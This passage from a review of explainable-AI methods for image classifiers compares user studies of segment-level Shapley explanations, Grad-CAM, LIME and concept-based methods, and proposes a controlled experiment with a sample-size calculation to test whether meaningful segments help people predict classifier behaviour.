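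The preference is too strong to be luck, even with six raters. But the students were comparing EAC's clean cut-out of a train with scattered pixels, fragments and, in one example, the entire image. KernelSHAP also estimates Shapley values, and it was preferred for only eight pictures. The students were therefore probably responding to the object-shaped display rather than to how EAC divides the credit. A cut-out of a randomly chosen SAM mask would have been a useful comparison, because it would look just as tidy but contain no information about the classifier.

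The ShapBPT study allows a cleaner comparison. Rashid and colleagues asked 20 graduate students, who knew machine learning but not explanation methods in depth, to rank four unlabelled maps from most to least helpful for understanding the prediction. Each student ranked the maps for four pictures (a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench), giving 80 rankings.

| Map | Ranked first | Average rank |
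|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT's colour-based tree | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| Rectangular grid | 6% | 3.24 |

The most informative contrast is between the tree and the grid. Both maps use the Owen formula with 1,000 classifier runs and the same grey fill, and only the regions differ. The tree's lead over the grid is also the only one of its three leads that is significant at the usual 5 percent level, with a p-value of 0.00008. The p-values are 0.079 against Grad-CAM and 0.092 against LIME. (LIME has the worse average rank of the two, so its p-value should be the smaller one if the test used these averages directly. Rashid and colleagues may have combined each student's four rankings first.)

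People liked an Owen-value map much more when its regions followed colours. Grad-CAM, which doesn't use Shapley values, ranked above both LIME's superpixels and the grid, so a principled formula evidently didn't make up for an unattractive map. When the students explained their choices, they praised the appearance of the tree's maps, calling them crisp, with little noise or blur.

The four pictures came from a set of correctly classified images, so the students never saw a map of a mistake. When a classifier identifies a butterfly correctly, a map that outlines the butterfly looks helpful whether or not the classifier used the whole butterfly. A stronger preference study would include photographs that the classifier got wrong and some that it got right because of the background.

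### Recognising what an explanation shows

A recognition test is more demanding than asking people which explanation they prefer, because its answers can be right or wrong. Elisha and colleagues ran such a test for ConEx, which builds heat maps from named parts such as floppy ears. In each question, the 58 participants saw a picture with one concept highlighted and chose which of five groups of example regions from the same class matched it. Each person answered 15 questions, five for each of three methods.

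| Method | Correct match | Concepts people could recognise |
|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

Guessing would give 20 percent in the first column. People matched ACE's concepts far better than MCD's but didn't find them more recognisable, so the two measures capture different things. The numbers also depend on the study, since ACE scored only 43 percent in the similar test of HU-MCD.

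The matching task measures only whether people recognise a concept when they see it again, so someone could answer every question correctly without knowing that a classifier was involved.

Similar tasks can be ambiguous even as tests of recognition. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025), 72 people picked the odd one out among five pictures, matched pictures to a concept and named concepts in one or two words. In one example, the odd one out was both the only bird and the only animal with a black coat. A participant could choose the right picture with the wrong concept in mind, so the naming question is a useful addition.

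In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested whether marking where a concept appears helps people interpret it. Thirty-eight volunteers rated groups of example pictures for interpretability on a five-point scale. For each concept, some volunteers saw the pictures with pixels marked and others saw them unmarked. Marking raised the ratings by about half a point for concepts from the network's early layers, such as curves. However, the plotted comparison covers only concepts that scored 2.5 or less without marking. Concepts picked for their low scores tend to score higher when other people rate them, so part of the gain may be chance.

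### Predicting what the classifier will do

A prediction test asks people to forecast the classifier's answer on new pictures. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran one with 1,150 people. It works like this:

1. Participants study pictures together with the classifier's answers and explanations.
2. They see new pictures without any explanations and predict which of two answers the classifier gives.
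3. They repeat this over three sessions, so that the researchers can follow their learning.

Hiding the explanations in the second step matters because an explanation can reveal the answer. If a map labelled "husky" highlights the snow, anyone can predict "husky" by reading the label. Colin and colleagues also assigned different people to each kind of explanation, so nobody could improve just by seeing the same pictures twice. One group saw maps of what stands out visually, which contain no information about the classifier.

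They used three tasks. The first classifier told huskies from wolves by their backgrounds. The second identified leaves, which most people can't do. The third was an ordinary ImageNet classifier, tested on pictures of which it had misclassified half. These are the percentages of correct predictions, averaged over the sessions:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
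| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative map | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Sliding grey patch | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

In tests of how well people understood the model, Grad-CAM raised scores by 21 points on pictures of huskies and wolves, where the model relied entirely on the background. On ImageNet, people shown Grad-CAM scored six points lower than people shown no explanation, and none of the six methods tested improved scores. With about 30 people in each group, the six-point drop could be due to chance, but a benefit as large as the one for huskies and wolves would probably have shown up.

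Colin and colleagues also compared these results with automatic faithfulness scores, and the scores didn't predict which methods would help people. Measures of how complicated a map looks better predicted when maps would fail. A method with a high insertion score therefore still needs to be tested on people.

In *Sparks of Explainability*, a thesis that draws on this work, Fel (2024) concludes that heat maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. One suggested reason is that they show which parts of an image influence the classifier but not which features of those parts matter. Segments have the same limitation, so a reader shown a segment containing a black sheep may not know whether its colour or its shape mattered, and then can't predict how the classifier will label a white one.

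#### A newer test with mixed results

Geng and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 465 people, using VisionLogic and two older concept methods. They kept huskies and wolves but replaced the other tasks with otters against beavers and kit foxes against red foxes. These are again average percentages of correct predictions:

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
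|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| ACE | 68.7 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| CRAFT | 60.5 | 89.4 | 78.5 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

VisionLogic did significantly better than no explanation only for huskies and wolves. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that it did significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. People were already right 89 percent of the time without help. No method helped with the foxes.

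ACE builds its concepts from superpixels, yet it helped people no more than having no explanation in any of the three tasks. Dividing a picture into segments therefore doesn't guarantee that people learn how the classifier behaves. VisionLogic's success with huskies and wolves shows that coloured regions can teach people something about a classifier. However, VisionLogic chooses its regions by blurring them and checking the effect on internal features, and doesn't calculate Shapley values.

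The 2023 paper that introduced CRAFT reported significant improvements in two of three scenarios. In the newer experiment, people shown CRAFT's explanations of the husky classifier did almost eight points worse than people shown none. The participants, pictures and classifiers may all have differed between the two studies, so a method needs more than one successful test, preferably by people who didn't invent it.

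### Catching the classifier's mistakes

Someone checking a classifier needs to notice when it relies on the wrong feature. The wolf and husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues is encouraging because, after seeing superpixel explanations, most of the students recognized that the classifier might be using snow, although snow was an easy clue to understand.

People don't always object when an explanation reveals a flaw. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people photographs of trespassers near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous". They explained each verdict with five other photographs that the AI supposedly treated as similar. The AI was relying on background if all five had the same background as the original, and ignoring it if the backgrounds varied.

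Participants rated how well the AI had done its job, from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The first three features matter for safety, and participants sensibly preferred an AI that used them. The background was irrelevant, so they should have given a lower rating to an AI that relied on it. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated it at least five points lower, while 14 rated it at least five points higher and the other 40 rated it about the same. Yet a training video had warned them that photographs can be too similar, and that an AI with such narrow concepts may fail elsewhere.

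In a segment explanation, the problem would appear as "Background: +0.30", which is easier to notice than a background that repeats across five photographs. The reader would still have to decide that the background shouldn't matter, and most of Müller and Klausing's participants didn't. A short note such as "this score would fall on a different background" might help, provided someone has tested the claim.

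Explanations can also make wrong answers more convincing. HIVE, a 2022 study by Kim and colleagues with nearly 1,000 participants, tested Grad-CAM and three classifiers with built-in explanations. The explanations led people to trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and people couldn't reliably use them to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one task, participants saw four possible answers with their explanations and had to pick the correct answer. Colin and colleagues object that HIVE simplified some explanations to make the task easier, which hides a drawback of complicated explanations.

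Nguyen and colleagues tested heat maps on 320 lay people and 11 experts in a 2021 study. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, heat maps helped people no more than similar training pictures did. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people working with heat maps were less accurate than the classifier by itself. Colin and colleagues also cite an experiment with artificial pictures in which neither concepts nor altered copies of the picture helped people identify the features that biased a classifier.

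### What have segment-level Shapley values improved?

These studies measure four different outcomes, and success in one says little about the next.

| Outcome | Evidence for Shapley or Owen values on segments |
|---|---|
| Liking | Clear gains in the EAC and ShapBPT studies, and for the shape-based maps of Prabhakaran and colleagues |
| Recognising | No gain: people named the object slightly less often from those shape-based maps than from Grad-CAM |
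| Predicting | Not tested in any of these studies |
| Catching mistakes | Not tested in any of these studies |

The closest positive results for predicting and catching mistakes come from VisionLogic's regions and LIME's superpixels. They suggest that regions can help when a classifier relies on something simple and visible, such as snow, but they don't show that Shapley values would help more than another way of scoring the same regions. When there are only a few segments, Shapley values often rank them much as simpler methods do, so any extra benefit to readers may be small.

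### A fair test of the unit

Most comparisons, including EAC's, change several things at once. To find out whether meaningful segments help people, an experiment should change only the segments and keep the classifier, fill, estimator and colours the same.

One simple way is to turn the segmentation upside down. Suppose SAM divides a picture into ten segments. Flipping the outlines, but not the photograph, gives ten regions with the same shapes and areas that no longer follow the objects. With so few segments, the Shapley values can be exact for both versions, so sampling error can't favour either one. Four groups of people would then see:

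- the object segments with their true values
- the flipped segments with their true values
- the object segments with the values shuffled among them
- the pictures and the classifier's answers, with no explanation

The shuffled group is there because neat outlines might help by themselves, by drawing attention to the snow as a separate thing. None of the four groups should see names, since the flipped regions don't have any. A fifth group could see the object segments with names, to measure what the names add.

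Comparing segments with something closer to a pixel map requires another group of participants. Exact Shapley values for single pixels are infeasible to compute, so this group could see a grid of 196 squares, each 16 pixels wide. The grid's values have to be estimated by sampling, so the object segments in this comparison should use the same sampling method. The researchers should keep sampling until both sets of values settle. With the same number of runs for both, the squares' values would be noisier, and the test would measure how much computation each explanation needs as well as how readable it is.

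The test pictures should not show every husky on snow, because participants could then predict the classifier's answers perfectly just by recognising huskies. Half of the pictures should show huskies on grass or other dogs on snow, so that someone who only names the animal gets about half of the answers right. Before the experiment, the researchers should paste dogs onto new backgrounds to confirm that the classifier relies on the snow. They should also repeat the experiment with an ordinary classifier, since Colin and colleagues found that explanations helped people greatly in understanding the classifier that relied on snow, but found no benefit for ImageNet errors.

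Participants should make their own predictions before they say which explanation they like, so that the rating doesn't affect how they study the pictures. In a separate task, they can then see the model's predictions with explanations and accept or reject each one. Researchers should count wrong predictions accepted and right predictions rejected separately, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would lead them to reject right predictions along with the wrong ones.

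Such a test needs more people than most of these studies had. In the study of 8, 16 and 32 concepts, individual accuracy had a standard deviation of roughly 25 points. With that much variation, an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 98 people per group

or about 400 people for the four groups. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 390 per group, although giving each person more test pictures would reduce the variation. Geng and colleagues also found that scores pile up near 100 percent on easy tasks, which breaks the assumptions of the usual statistical tests, so the analysis should compare ranks or use harder pictures.

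If people predict better with object segments than with flipped ones, the choice of unit helps them. If they predict just as well with shuffled Shapley values as with true ones, they are learning from the outlines, and the values add nothing. If they like the shuffled version as much as the true one but predict worse with it, their approval doesn't show whether they have understood the classifier.
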